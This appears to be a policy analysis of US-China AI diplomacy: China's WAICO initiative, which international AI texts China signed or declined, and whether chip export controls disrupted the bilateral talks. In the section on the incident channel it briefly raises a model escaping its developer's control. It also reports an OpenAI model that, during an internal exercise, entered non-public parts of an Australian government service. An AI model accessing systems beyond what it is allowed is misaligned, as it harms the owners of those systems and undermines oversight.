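Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. In the same speech he said a shortage of AI chips was hindering development and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Xi promoted the plan at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit on 1 November, and Chinese officials were stepping up preparations by June 2026, as Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports.

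Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported 29 founding members in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) and said that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

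China's legislature approved the agreement to establish WAICO on 6 November (Beijing Daily, *Decision on Ratifying the Agreement to Establish WAICO*, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first member to ratify it and that WAICO had 38 founding members, but he did not name the latest one (Yicai, *China First to Ratify the WAICO Agreement*, 2026). He also spoke of getting the organisation running, so WAICO is not yet doing much.

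WAICO's members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* and repeats a Chinese estimate that they cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The estimate overstates their share of population, which is about 40 per cent, and China alone accounts for well over a third of that. The United States, the EU countries, Britain, Japan, South Korea and India are not members, so any rule that WAICO made would bind only one of the leading AI developers, China.

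WAICO's Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also admit observers and set up working groups. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by RCC, an association of communications authorities in former Soviet countries, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. Public descriptions of the agreement mention no power to inspect or penalise members.

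Chinese officials have presented this lightness as an advantage. In *WAICO Will Focus on Three Areas of Work*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua, Sun and Zhou (2026) write that WAICO is a platform for exchange and that joining it will not place unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development. It will give priority to training, joint research and access to AI services in developing countries, and then to matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it. Its third task is to support the UN.

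So the only binding agreement in the table places no obligations on China's AI developers. WAICO could still matter through technical standards. Most members have little AI industry of their own, and SESEC asks whether they will adopt Chinese standards by default. If they did, China would gain influence over how other countries use AI without accepting any new limit itself.

Sun and Zhou stress that WAICO's members remain free to cooperate with others. Georgia, Kenya, Pakistan and Senegal, for example, have each joined WAICO and endorsed the A Coruña text that China declined. China also belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a closer-knit Eurasian security group. The leaders of nine of its ten members adopted a declaration on AI cooperation, which Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces. India's leader is not among those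 named in the declaration.

Li proposed WAICO more than four months before Washington launched Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on the supply chain for AI and chips. These dates do not fit the view that WAICO is an answer to Pax Silica, which some policymakers in Washington hold, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). It is harder to say whether the chip controls themselves pushed China towards separate institutions.

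### Has the United States signed more than China?

Under Biden, the United States accepted every text in the table that it could join, while China stayed out of two. In September 2024 the United States also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, a binding treaty that China had no part in negotiating. Since Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States has declined the Paris statement and the A Coruña text and has voted against appointing the members of the UN panel. Over the same period, China has declined only the A Coruña text.

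The leaders' public positions follow the same pattern. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026). Xi had devoted a quarter of his July speech at the Shanghai conference to AI safety. Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing who favours more cooperation, quotes Xi's call for every country to set up early warning and emergency response systems. But Xiao criticises China for not publishing an agenda for its talks with the United States.

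The texts do not show that China is now more willing than the United States to accept international rules, because none of them would have required China to give up much. The United States turned down the Paris and A Coruña texts even though nobody was withholding AI chips from it. It disliked regulation or wanted to keep its options open, and similar reasons may be enough to explain a Chinese refusal.

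### Why did China refuse?

China has not publicly blamed the chip controls for any refusal in the table and has rarely given any reason, so its reasons have to be inferred. After the Seoul summit on military AI in September 2024, its foreign ministry said only that China had attended by invitation, had explained its own principles and remained open to working with others.

The best case for a link with chip controls is that same summit. Days before it opened, BIS published new controls on chipmaking technology, and the Netherlands, one of the summit's co-hosts, extended its licence requirement to more of ASML's machines. Chinese diplomats may well have been unwilling to endorse a Dutch and South Korean text that week.

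Two other decisions fit poorly with the idea that new US restrictions are the main reason for China's refusals. China signed at Bletchley two weeks after BIS had tightened the controls, and it refused the A Coruña text in February 2026, three weeks after BIS had made the H200 easier to buy. There are too few cases for a statistical test, but the subject of a text predicts China's answer much better than the latest chip rule does.

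China's desire to keep its military freedom of action best explains these choices. It fits China's refusal of two REAIM texts in a row, its abstention on autonomous weapons, and its endorsement of the first REAIM text in The Hague, which was less demanding than the later ones. China does not seem to object to the principle of human control of weapons, because it accepted versions of it in its pledges to Biden and Trump. It may prefer to make such promises to the United States, the one military rival that makes them in return.

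China's preference for the UN explains less of its behavior than its statements suggest. The preference could explain why China avoids texts that American allies have drafted. But China signed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts, none of which came from the UN, and it abstained on autonomous weapons at the UN. It has also built WAICO as an independent body. Beijing seems to favor the UN most on civilian AI and where developing countries have a majority.

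The Seoul ministerial statement of May 2024 is the only civilian text that China did not sign, and neither chips nor military policy is a good explanation. The statement was more specific than the Bletchley Declaration, because ministers discussed thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. That may have deterred China, or China may have resented being excluded from the leaders' session.

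China has been reluctant to sign some international texts, but it does regulate AI at home. Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, describes China's domestic AI rules in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* as the most extensive in the world, with mandatory registration and testing of models. Sheehan nevertheless thinks that binding agreements with real force between the two countries are probably impossible for now. China already restricts what its developers may release, so an international limit would differ mainly in giving foreigners a say in the rule and a right to check compliance. No government has formally proposed such a limit in any of these forums, so China has not yet had to accept or refuse one.

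## Did new chip restrictions disrupt US–China talks on AI?

The United States has tightened its chip controls three times since 2023 within a month of a meeting with China that had AI on the agenda, and each meeting went ahead. The shortest interval was in November 2026, when BIS released its rule on rented chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. A planned second round of the 2024 Geneva talks never took place, and neither government has explained why.

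### Woodside and Geneva

At a summit in Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI, even though they openly disagreed about chip controls. BIS had announced its second chip rule 29 days earlier, and most of it took effect two days after the summit. According to the White House readout, the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI and make it safer. In the Chinese readout, Xi complained that US export controls, investment screening and sanctions were seriously harming China's legitimate interests. Biden did not offer to loosen the controls.

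The Chinese delegation attended the first session of the AI talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024 despite new US trade measures. A week earlier, the US Commerce Department had revoked licences that let Intel and Qualcomm sell laptop and phone chips to Huawei. On the day of the talks, Biden announced steep tariff increases on Chinese electric vehicles, batteries, solar cells and medical products, as The Diplomat noted at the time.

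Accounts of the talks differ. McGuire writes that the United States sent technical experts to describe the greatest shared risks, while China sent "diplomats who complained about U.S. export controls on AI chips". According to the Chinese readout, China did take a stern position on American restrictions in AI, but its delegation also included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the internet regulator. Both governments called the discussion constructive. The United States also complained about Chinese misuse of AI, though its spokeswoman did not say what kind.

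McGuire concludes that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get technology. That is possible, but one session is weak evidence for it. A government that considers the chip controls unfair will probably say so at any meeting about AI, whatever else it wants. McGuire is also defending his own policy position, that Washington should tighten the controls and keep them out of the talks.

### Why did no second round follow?

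The Geneva complaint did not end the AI dialogue. The Chinese readout of Jake Sullivan's visit to Beijing in late August 2024 still listed a second round of AI talks, to be held at an appropriate time. On 5 September, BIS published new controls on chipmaking technology. The second round had not taken place when Biden left office in January 2025.

China moved closer to the American position on human control of nuclear weapons after the September controls. This counts against the possibility that the controls discouraged Beijing, although the dates allow for it. On 16 November 2024, ten weeks after the controls, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Diplomat had pointed out in May that Washington had publicly made such a pledge while China had remained silent. At the same meeting, Xi criticised the "small yard, high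 fence" policy and named China's right to development as one of four red lines that Washington should not cross.

The missing session has more ordinary explanations. The US presidential election was approaching, and the Chinese had little reason to begin detailed work with officials who might soon leave. If McGuire's opinion of Geneva was common in the White House, the Americans were not in a hurry either.

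From January 2025, the United States caused most of the delay. The new administration did not say whether it would continue the talks, and its AI Action Plan, published that July, called for countering Chinese influence in international AI bodies. Trump and Xi concentrated on trade when they met in South Korea in October, although the Chinese readout mentioned AI as a promising area for cooperation. McGuire, who opposes Beijing's position, writes that the Chinese government "has long sought" an AI dialogue, which makes it unlikely that China was refusing to meet.

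### The talks resume

At the Beijing summit in May 2026, the two governments agreed to try again at talks on AI, but they did not announce this jointly. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced one at that point, although Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had more or less confirmed it to the media. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit opens with a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and an invitation for Xi to visit Washington in the autumn.

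Some experts hoped for little from the new dialogue. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommended regular contact between technical specialists, without concessions by either side. Paul Triolo had suggested a crisis mechanism in which the governments would also define red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation. Brookings considered this more than anyone could reasonably expect from the next phase.

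The first session took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, days before Xi's state visit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team and met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents, and that chip controls were not part of the talks.

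That separation was only partial. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying that the AI session was part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations. The same delegations also discussed tariff cuts and extending the trade truce that week. In Geneva, a foreign ministry official had led the Chinese side, and chips came up in the AI meeting because there was no better place to raise them. In New York, a vice-premier with authority over trade could raise chips under another agenda item.

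After Xi's visit, each government published its own text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both versions, which are nearly identical. Besides the dialogue, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House wrote that the next exchange would happen "by November 2026", while the Chinese text had "in November 2026". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text still called it AI.

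The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). A month later he went further and proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

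### What is the incident channel for?

The channel is the most practical result of the 2026 talks. If a model escapes its developer's control or attacks foreign computers, the developer's government could warn the other government before it mistakes the event for a deliberate attack. But the two sides need a threshold for when to send a warning. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. If a similar model had entered a Chinese system, US officials would have had no agreed way to decide whether to call Beijing.

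EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel, what counts as a serious incident or what should happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who compares the channel with Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow but warns that the US and China have no common criteria for using it. On the four levels of commitment, the channel is moving from a dialogue towards an agreed procedure but is not yet one.

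Chinese negotiators seem to have known this. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, quotes people involved in the negotiations who said time had been very short in September and that the specific issues would wait for November. The account expected three topics:

- a common way to classify AI risks by type and severity
- rules for reporting incidents, including deadlines and consequences for failing to report
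- a place for AI in wider exchanges between the two countries, with more voices from other countries

The list in the state media does not include chips. If the list is accurate, Beijing did not plan to repeat its Geneva complaint in this forum. The list also goes further on incident reports than anything Washington has announced, although it is not binding.

Bessent set out the American agenda in New York on 10 November. He expected the governments to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not include these subjects. The plan did not involve slowing AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

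### The rule before Shenzhen

BIS released the rule on rented chips on Monday 16 November. Two Chinese ministries condemned it the next day.

In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), Guo accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between China and other countries, said the rule ran counter to what the two sides had agreed, and said China would take "necessary steps" to protect its interests. The commerce ministry's statement, in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), was similar but left more room for talks. The ministry asked Washington to return to "consultation and cooperation" and promised countermeasures only if the US insisted on "going its own way". Neither ministry threatened the AI dialogue or the summit.

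On 18 November Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). They talked for an hour the following day, when the rule took effect. Xi spoke of managing differences and building on recent progress. The two leaders also met Vladimir Putin, and *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (Scripps News, 2026) reports agreements among the three on energy and nuclear risks.

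The AI result was the understanding on human involvement in military decisions. Bessent said on American television on 20 November that competition between the two countries would not affect it, AsiaOne reports. In May, McGuire had predicted that nuclear weapons would probably be "a class of one", with neither country giving up the advantages of AI in any other part of its armed forces. The Shenzhen understanding may be an early counterexample, but Bessent said only that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and a government can decide for itself which actions are major.

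BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader outcome but deserves caution. It also says the leaders agreed to maintain the trade truce, whereas according to the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, they left the truce for a later meeting.

It is unclear whether the November session of the AI dialogue took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for it. A week later, a caption to an article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri on the Chinese news site Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for November. Bessent had said before the trip that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the November exchange. If so, it was much shorter than the discussion Yuyuan Tantian had described, and there was no sign of a common risk scale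 or reporting deadlines.

There is no clear public evidence on whether Xi raised chips with Trump. Bessent discussed H200 licences and remote access in the same interview, but as American policy, not something the leaders had negotiated. He said the allegations about Nvidia's Jensen Huang and a suspected Chinese spy had not come up.

### Do the dates line up?

If new restrictions disrupted the talks, long gaps or cancellations should follow each tightening, and agreements should follow each easing. The table pairs each main change in US policy with the next step the two governments took together on AI.

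| US measure | Date | Direction | Next joint step on AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chip rule | 7 Oct 2022 | tighter | Woodside, agreement to hold talks | 13 months |
| Second chip rule | 17 Oct 2023 | tighter | Woodside, agreement to hold talks | 29 days |
| Huawei licences revoked | 7 May 2024 | tighter | Geneva, first session | 7 days |
| Chipmaking technology | 5 Sep 2024 | tighter | Lima, nuclear pledge | 10 weeks |
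| Memory, machines, 140 companies | 2 Dec 2024 | tighter | Beijing, agreement to hold talks | 17 months |
| Diffusion and factory rules | Jan 2025 | tighter | Beijing, agreement to hold talks | 16 months |
| H20 ban | Apr 2025 | tighter | Beijing, agreement to hold talks | 13 months |
| H20 sales resume | Jul 2025 | looser | Beijing, agreement to hold talks | 10 months |
| Affiliates rule | 29 Sep 2025 | tighter | Beijing, agreement to hold talks | 7 months |
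| Affiliates rule suspended | 10 Nov 2025 | looser | Beijing, agreement to hold talks | 6 months |
| H200 sales allowed | Jan 2026 | looser | Beijing, agreement to hold talks | 4 months |
| Rented chips | 16 Nov 2026 | tighter | Shenzhen, military understanding | 3 days |

The shortest intervals between a change in the controls and a summit or session all followed a tightening, so Beijing had three good opportunities to cancel in protest and used none. This does not mean that restrictions produce agreements, because officials set the dates of summits and sessions weeks or months ahead, and the measures happened to fall shortly before them.

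The long gap from December 2024 to May 2026 is harder to interpret. It began with a large tightening of controls, as the disruption theory predicts, and ended four months after Washington allowed sales of the H200. But Trump took office seven weeks into the gap with little interest in AI diplomacy, and no talks followed two easings in 2025. The H200 decision, the trade truce and growing alarm about what the newest models could do may each have improved the atmosphere in Beijing. The September agreement followed what *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* describes as weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation.

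### When Beijing does break off talks

China has suspended talks with the United States before, so its restraint over AI is not just a habit of attending everything.

China's foreign ministry cancelled three sets of military contacts with the US on 5 August 2022, three days after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, landed in Taiwan. It also suspended cooperation in five other areas, including climate change. China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and saw the visit as an affront to its sovereignty. The climate talks were unrelated to Taiwan, but they mattered to John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, so suspending them was a way to punish Washington.

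China had broken off the climate talks over Taiwan, but it resumed them after Biden and Xi met in Bali on 14 November 2022. BIS had issued its first chip rule, which imposed the most sweeping chip controls China had ever faced, only five weeks before the meeting.

China suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024, after a single session the previous November. Its foreign ministry blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. The AI process was about as old and had produced just as little. Beijing could have suspended it in the same way to punish Washington for the chip controls, but the plan for a second round of AI talks was still in place in August.

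For trade and technology disputes, China has usually restricted exports instead. It did this several times after American chip measures:

- **October 2023.** Three days after the second chip rule, China announced export licences for some kinds of graphite, a battery material.
- **December 2024.** A day after the package on memory and machines, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers use the first two.
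- **October 2025.** Ten days after the affiliates rule, it announced much wider controls on rare earths. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence for some products containing as little as 0.1 per cent Chinese rare earths by value.

China had also put seven rare earths under licence in April 2025, but that was an answer to Trump's tariffs.

China's new rare-earth controls in October 2025 got Washington to suspend the affiliates rule. Trump first threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff and questioned whether he should still meet Xi, but they met on 30 October. Beijing suspended its controls as well, and agreed to drop its investigations into American companies in the chip supply chain, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025).

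This explains Beijing's behaviour in Shenzhen better than indifference to chips does. American manufacturers need rare earths, so China can change a US export rule by threatening to withhold them. Threatening to stop talks on AI risks would hardly move an administration that went more than a year without them. It would also risk a dialogue that China had long wanted and that presents it as Washington's equal. In 2022, by contrast, Beijing could hurt Biden by stopping climate talks because he wanted them more than Beijing did.

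### How much can so few cases prove?

The three meetings that went ahead after new restrictions are the most useful part of the record, but three is a very small sample. If Beijing had a 50% chance of cancelling after each new restriction, all three meetings would still go ahead one time in eight. The record is good evidence that restrictions don't always stop the talks, but it does little to rule out that they sometimes do.

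Washington also chooses when to publish new restrictions, as Lutnick's reported delays showed. If officials postpone measures that might wreck a summit, they will publish only measures that Beijing is likely to tolerate just before one. The November rule was easier to tolerate than a ban because it allowed case-by-case licensing and gave existing data centres a grace period.

The H200 was still available under licence, and both sides had strong reasons to meet that were unrelated to AI. The trade truce was keeping tariffs down, and a Chinese walkout would have put it at risk as well as the AI talks. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that in September the governments had extended the truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027, and that American officials were complaining that Chinese deliveries of rare earths were falling short. Xi was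 also hosting Asia-Pacific leaders that week and would not have wanted any of them to stay away.

The talks have also involved only small concessions, which even an angry government could make. China has agreed to meet, to set up a channel and to keep humans involved in decisions that its generals probably want to control anyway. Resentment over chips might matter much more if the next step were to let American experts examine Chinese models, but no such proposal has yet tested this.

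Three days is also little time for China to retaliate. China took ten days to respond to the affiliates rule, and its commerce ministry left its November 2026 threat open. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. According to AsiaOne, the tariff cuts and the future of the truce will probably wait until then. The meeting comes before the comment period on the chip rule closes on 19 January, so Beijing can still ask for changes to the rule as part of a trade deal.

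## Do the controls make China less willing to accept AI rules?

The chip controls have probably made Chinese officials more suspicious of American proposals on AI, but it is hard to name a rule that China would have accepted without them. Critics describe five ways the controls could make China less willing to accept rules. Safety rules may look like another way to hold China back. A country that is behind may want to catch up before it accepts limits. Rules may seem unfair if those who write them also withhold the technology. Exclusion may push China to build its own institutions. Experts from the two countries may also meet less often.

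### Paul Triolo's case

Triolo makes the broadest claim, writing in his 2025 essay for The Cairo Review that US policy on AI and China "has blocked—and will continue to preclude—progress" towards an international safety regime. He assumes that no rules can work worldwide without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. He argues that Washington treats AI as a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) and restricts chips to win it. Many American officials believe that the winner would gain a permanent advantage.

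Triolo thinks this belief is dangerous even if it is wrong. If each government fears that the other is about to win, neither will want to slow its own developers. The leading companies will work more closely with their governments and publish less, so outsiders will find it harder to judge how close anyone is to winning. A frightened government might then attack the other side's data centres, and Beijing might even move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced American chips.

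He proposes regular US–China talks on artificial general intelligence, with looser controls on chips for running models as a confidence-building measure. He also suggests reviving the Bletchley summits with Britain as mediator and admitting Chinese companies to the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body founded by American developers. He cites past agreements on nuclear testing and proliferation as evidence that Washington can negotiate with Beijing about dangerous technology.

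The United States and China have since resumed talks and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and China has backed a UN scientific panel, all with the controls in force, so "blocked" is too strong a word. Triolo is right that there is still no safety regime. But the Trump administration rejects international governance of AI on principle, so lifting the controls would not by itself lead the United States to sign an agreement.

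Some of the evidence against Triolo's claim comes from his own work. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of that July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes a growing network of Chinese organisations that test advanced models, and says China has largely settled whether it needs dedicated safety institutions. This network grew while the controls were in force. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which draws on Triolo's work, identifies another obstacle. Neither government has an institution that combines the skill to test advanced models with the authority to make commitments, and this lack of capacity "may be the more immediate constraint".

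Triolo put his case more cautiously in May 2026, in a reply to a policy memo in which Anthropic credited export controls with protecting the democracies' lead in compute. According to the news site Domino Theory, he wrote that publicly blaming Chinese progress on loopholes and illicit copying would make technical safety talks "harder, not easier". This claim is easier to defend than the claim that US policy has blocked all progress, and it concerns how Washington talks about China as well as which chips it withholds.

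### Do safety rules look like containment?

The US government has repeatedly cited national security to justify its chip rules, so Chinese officials may reasonably question its motives when it proposes rules for AI safety. It could use a testing standard as grounds for keeping Chinese models out of foreign markets, or a limit on training to protect an American lead.

Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, warned before the September talks that safety discussions could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI law in Beijing, makes a similar point in People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026), saying that abuse of the concept of security has "severely undermined mutual trust" in technology cooperation. But she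 blames confrontation in cyberspace and competition over critical information infrastructure for the barriers to cooperation on security standards and risk assessment.

In his July speech in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), Xi Jinping called for early warning systems and for AI that always stays under human control. In the next sentence he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. AP interpreted this as a rebuke to Washington for its technology restrictions in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026). That is the natural reading, although Xi did not mention chips or export controls.

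The suspicion extends to precautions by private companies. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model, which could find unknown flaws in widely used software. A commentary on the website China-US Focus described the result as a "comprehensive escalation of technological containment". Americans are suspicious too. The Asia Society roadmap notes that when Chinese researchers say they need access to a model to judge its safety, people in Washington can easily take this as a request for American technology.

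Beijing has still discussed details despite its suspicion. China agreed to the incident channel after Bessent proposed a warning system. Yuyuan Tantian, which had warned of containment, later described an agenda for November that included deadlines for reporting incidents and consequences for missing them. Suspicion may matter more if a rule would let foreigners examine Chinese models, but nobody has yet proposed one to Beijing.

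A related problem is whether China can rely on American promises. Alvin Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, writes with colleagues that he found his Chinese contacts in Shanghai willing to cooperate but doubtful that the United States would honour an agreement. The controls give them some reason for doubt, since the United States banned the H20 chip and then allowed it again within four months. But the United States also left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and has twice left the Paris climate agreement, so Chinese negotiators would have reason for doubt even without the controls.

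### Does China want to catch up first?

China's nuclear history is the best precedent for the idea that a country resists limits while it is behind. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons except underground. China, which had not yet tested a bomb, denounced the treaty as a fraud. It carried out its first test the following year and 44 more by July 1996, then signed a treaty banning all tests that September. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

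Something similar happened in 2020, when the United States wanted China to join its nuclear talks with Russia. Fu Cong, then head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department and now China's ambassador to the UN, said China would be happy to join if the United States first reduced its arsenal to the size of China's. The American arsenal was more than ten times as large at the time.

If Beijing thinks about AI in the same way, controls that keep China behind will also make it slower to accept limits. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that while Chinese models lagged, decision makers treated the safety of general-purpose models as "a distant, and low priority concern". Their statements became more forward-looking as the models approached the frontier. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University dean who chairs a national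 expert committee on AI governance, also links China's responsibility to its position in AI. Asked by the newsletter Pekingnology about China's fear of falling behind, he said the concern "certainly exists", but that China is now in the leading group and must help find the way forward.

Another explanation for this change is that Chinese models, besides coming closer to American ones, have become more dangerous in their own right. Once a Chinese company has a model that can break into computer networks, Beijing has reason to worry whatever models the Americans have. Chinese research fits this explanation at least as well. Thorbecke cites figures from Concordia AI, a research group, showing that the number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety published each month rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, when Chinese models still trailed by several months. Companies have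 changed less. Only five of China's ten leading developers published safety test results with any model they released over the previous year.

If China's interest in safety depends on the absolute capability of its models, the controls delay that interest only as long as they delay the models, which is less than a year on most measures.

The design of a limit matters too. Suppose the two governments froze their stocks of AI chips. China has roughly 9 per cent of the world's AI compute and would stay far behind for as long as the freeze lasted, so Beijing would almost certainly refuse. A common ceiling on the size of a training run would affect the two countries differently. If the ceiling were 10²⁶ operations, 100,000 H100s could reach it in about a month:

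10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or 29 days

China already has the equivalent of about two million H100s, so its largest developers could plausibly train up to the ceiling, while American developers would have to stop there. Wanting to catch up is a good reason for China to reject a freeze, but not to reject a ceiling of this kind.

Military AI is harder to limit in any form. In *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), a Chinese-language collection from Tsinghua University on AI in China and the United States, Qi Haotian of Peking University writes that each side invests more because it fears falling behind, and that neither will willingly give way. He writes that the two could win the race and lose their security. Qi attributes this to military rivalry and does not blame the chip controls.

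### Is it unfair to withhold the technology?

Chinese officials and state media also argue that countries cannot fairly write the rules for a technology while keeping it from others. The People's Daily Online article accuses Washington of "violating the rights of developing countries in pursuing science and technology advancement". In Shanghai, Xi warned against "new historical injustice in AI".

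Governments have made the same complaint about nuclear technology for more than half a century. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, only the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 are recognised as nuclear powers. India refused to join, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". Many developing countries did join, partly to secure peaceful nuclear technology. They then complained that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed after India's 1974 test, was withholding some of what the treaty had promised.

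Resentment kept India out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but about 190 countries accepted it even though it was openly unequal, and many of them complained about it. They wanted civilian nuclear technology, and they wanted their neighbours not to have nuclear weapons. Their experience suggests that unfairness makes an agreement harder to reach but doesn't necessarily prevent one. The chip controls are in one respect harder to accept than the nuclear rules, because Washington has not offered China any technology in return for good conduct on AI.

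China is also in a much stronger position than most countries that complained about nuclear rules. It makes its own AI chips, and its best models are only months behind the leading American ones. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, notes that Beijing's claim to belong to the developing world looks increasingly strained. China's view of nuclear rules changed as its position did. For years it attacked the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, although it was one of the five countries the treaty recognized as nuclear-weapon states. It joined the treaty in 1992 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004.

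Graylin and colleagues cite press reports from July that Chinese authorities were considering export limits on the country's most advanced AI models. If China adopted them, it would struggle to argue that a country that withholds AI from others has no right to help write the rules. This fairness argument may therefore matter more for winning China support from countries with little AI industry than for determining which limits Beijing itself accepts.

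### Does exclusion lead China to build its own institutions?

In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls WAICO a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies. Graylin agrees that China intends it to compete, but finds that WAICO's planned work closely matches what the UN wants to do.

Beijing might well have founded such a body even without the export controls. It launched the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2016, although the United States was not withholding technology in that field, and Britain and Germany joined. A separate institution also need not mean less cooperation. In February 2025, three months after Washington launched its network of safety institutes without China, Chinese researchers presented the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris. It links existing Chinese laboratories and institutes and, among other things,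 gives foreign safety researchers someone to talk to.

China's technology strategy also combines self-reliance with openness to other countries. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, traces this strategy in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* to American sanctions on the telecoms company ZTE in 2018. Weeks after the sanctions, Xi told scientists that China could not obtain, buy or beg for core technologies. In Loke's account, Beijing decided to make more of them at home but keep its links with foreign researchers, and it later promoted open models that anyone can download.

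Excluding China from meetings is a separate policy from restricting chip exports. Washington could invite Chinese model testers to join its network without licensing any H200 sales to China.

### Are experts meeting less often?

Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar who favours more cooperation, wrote in September 2026 that Chinese and American researchers had fewer and fewer chances to deal with each other directly. Xiao wants them to be able to meet without fearing that doing so will make later travel or academic exchanges harder.

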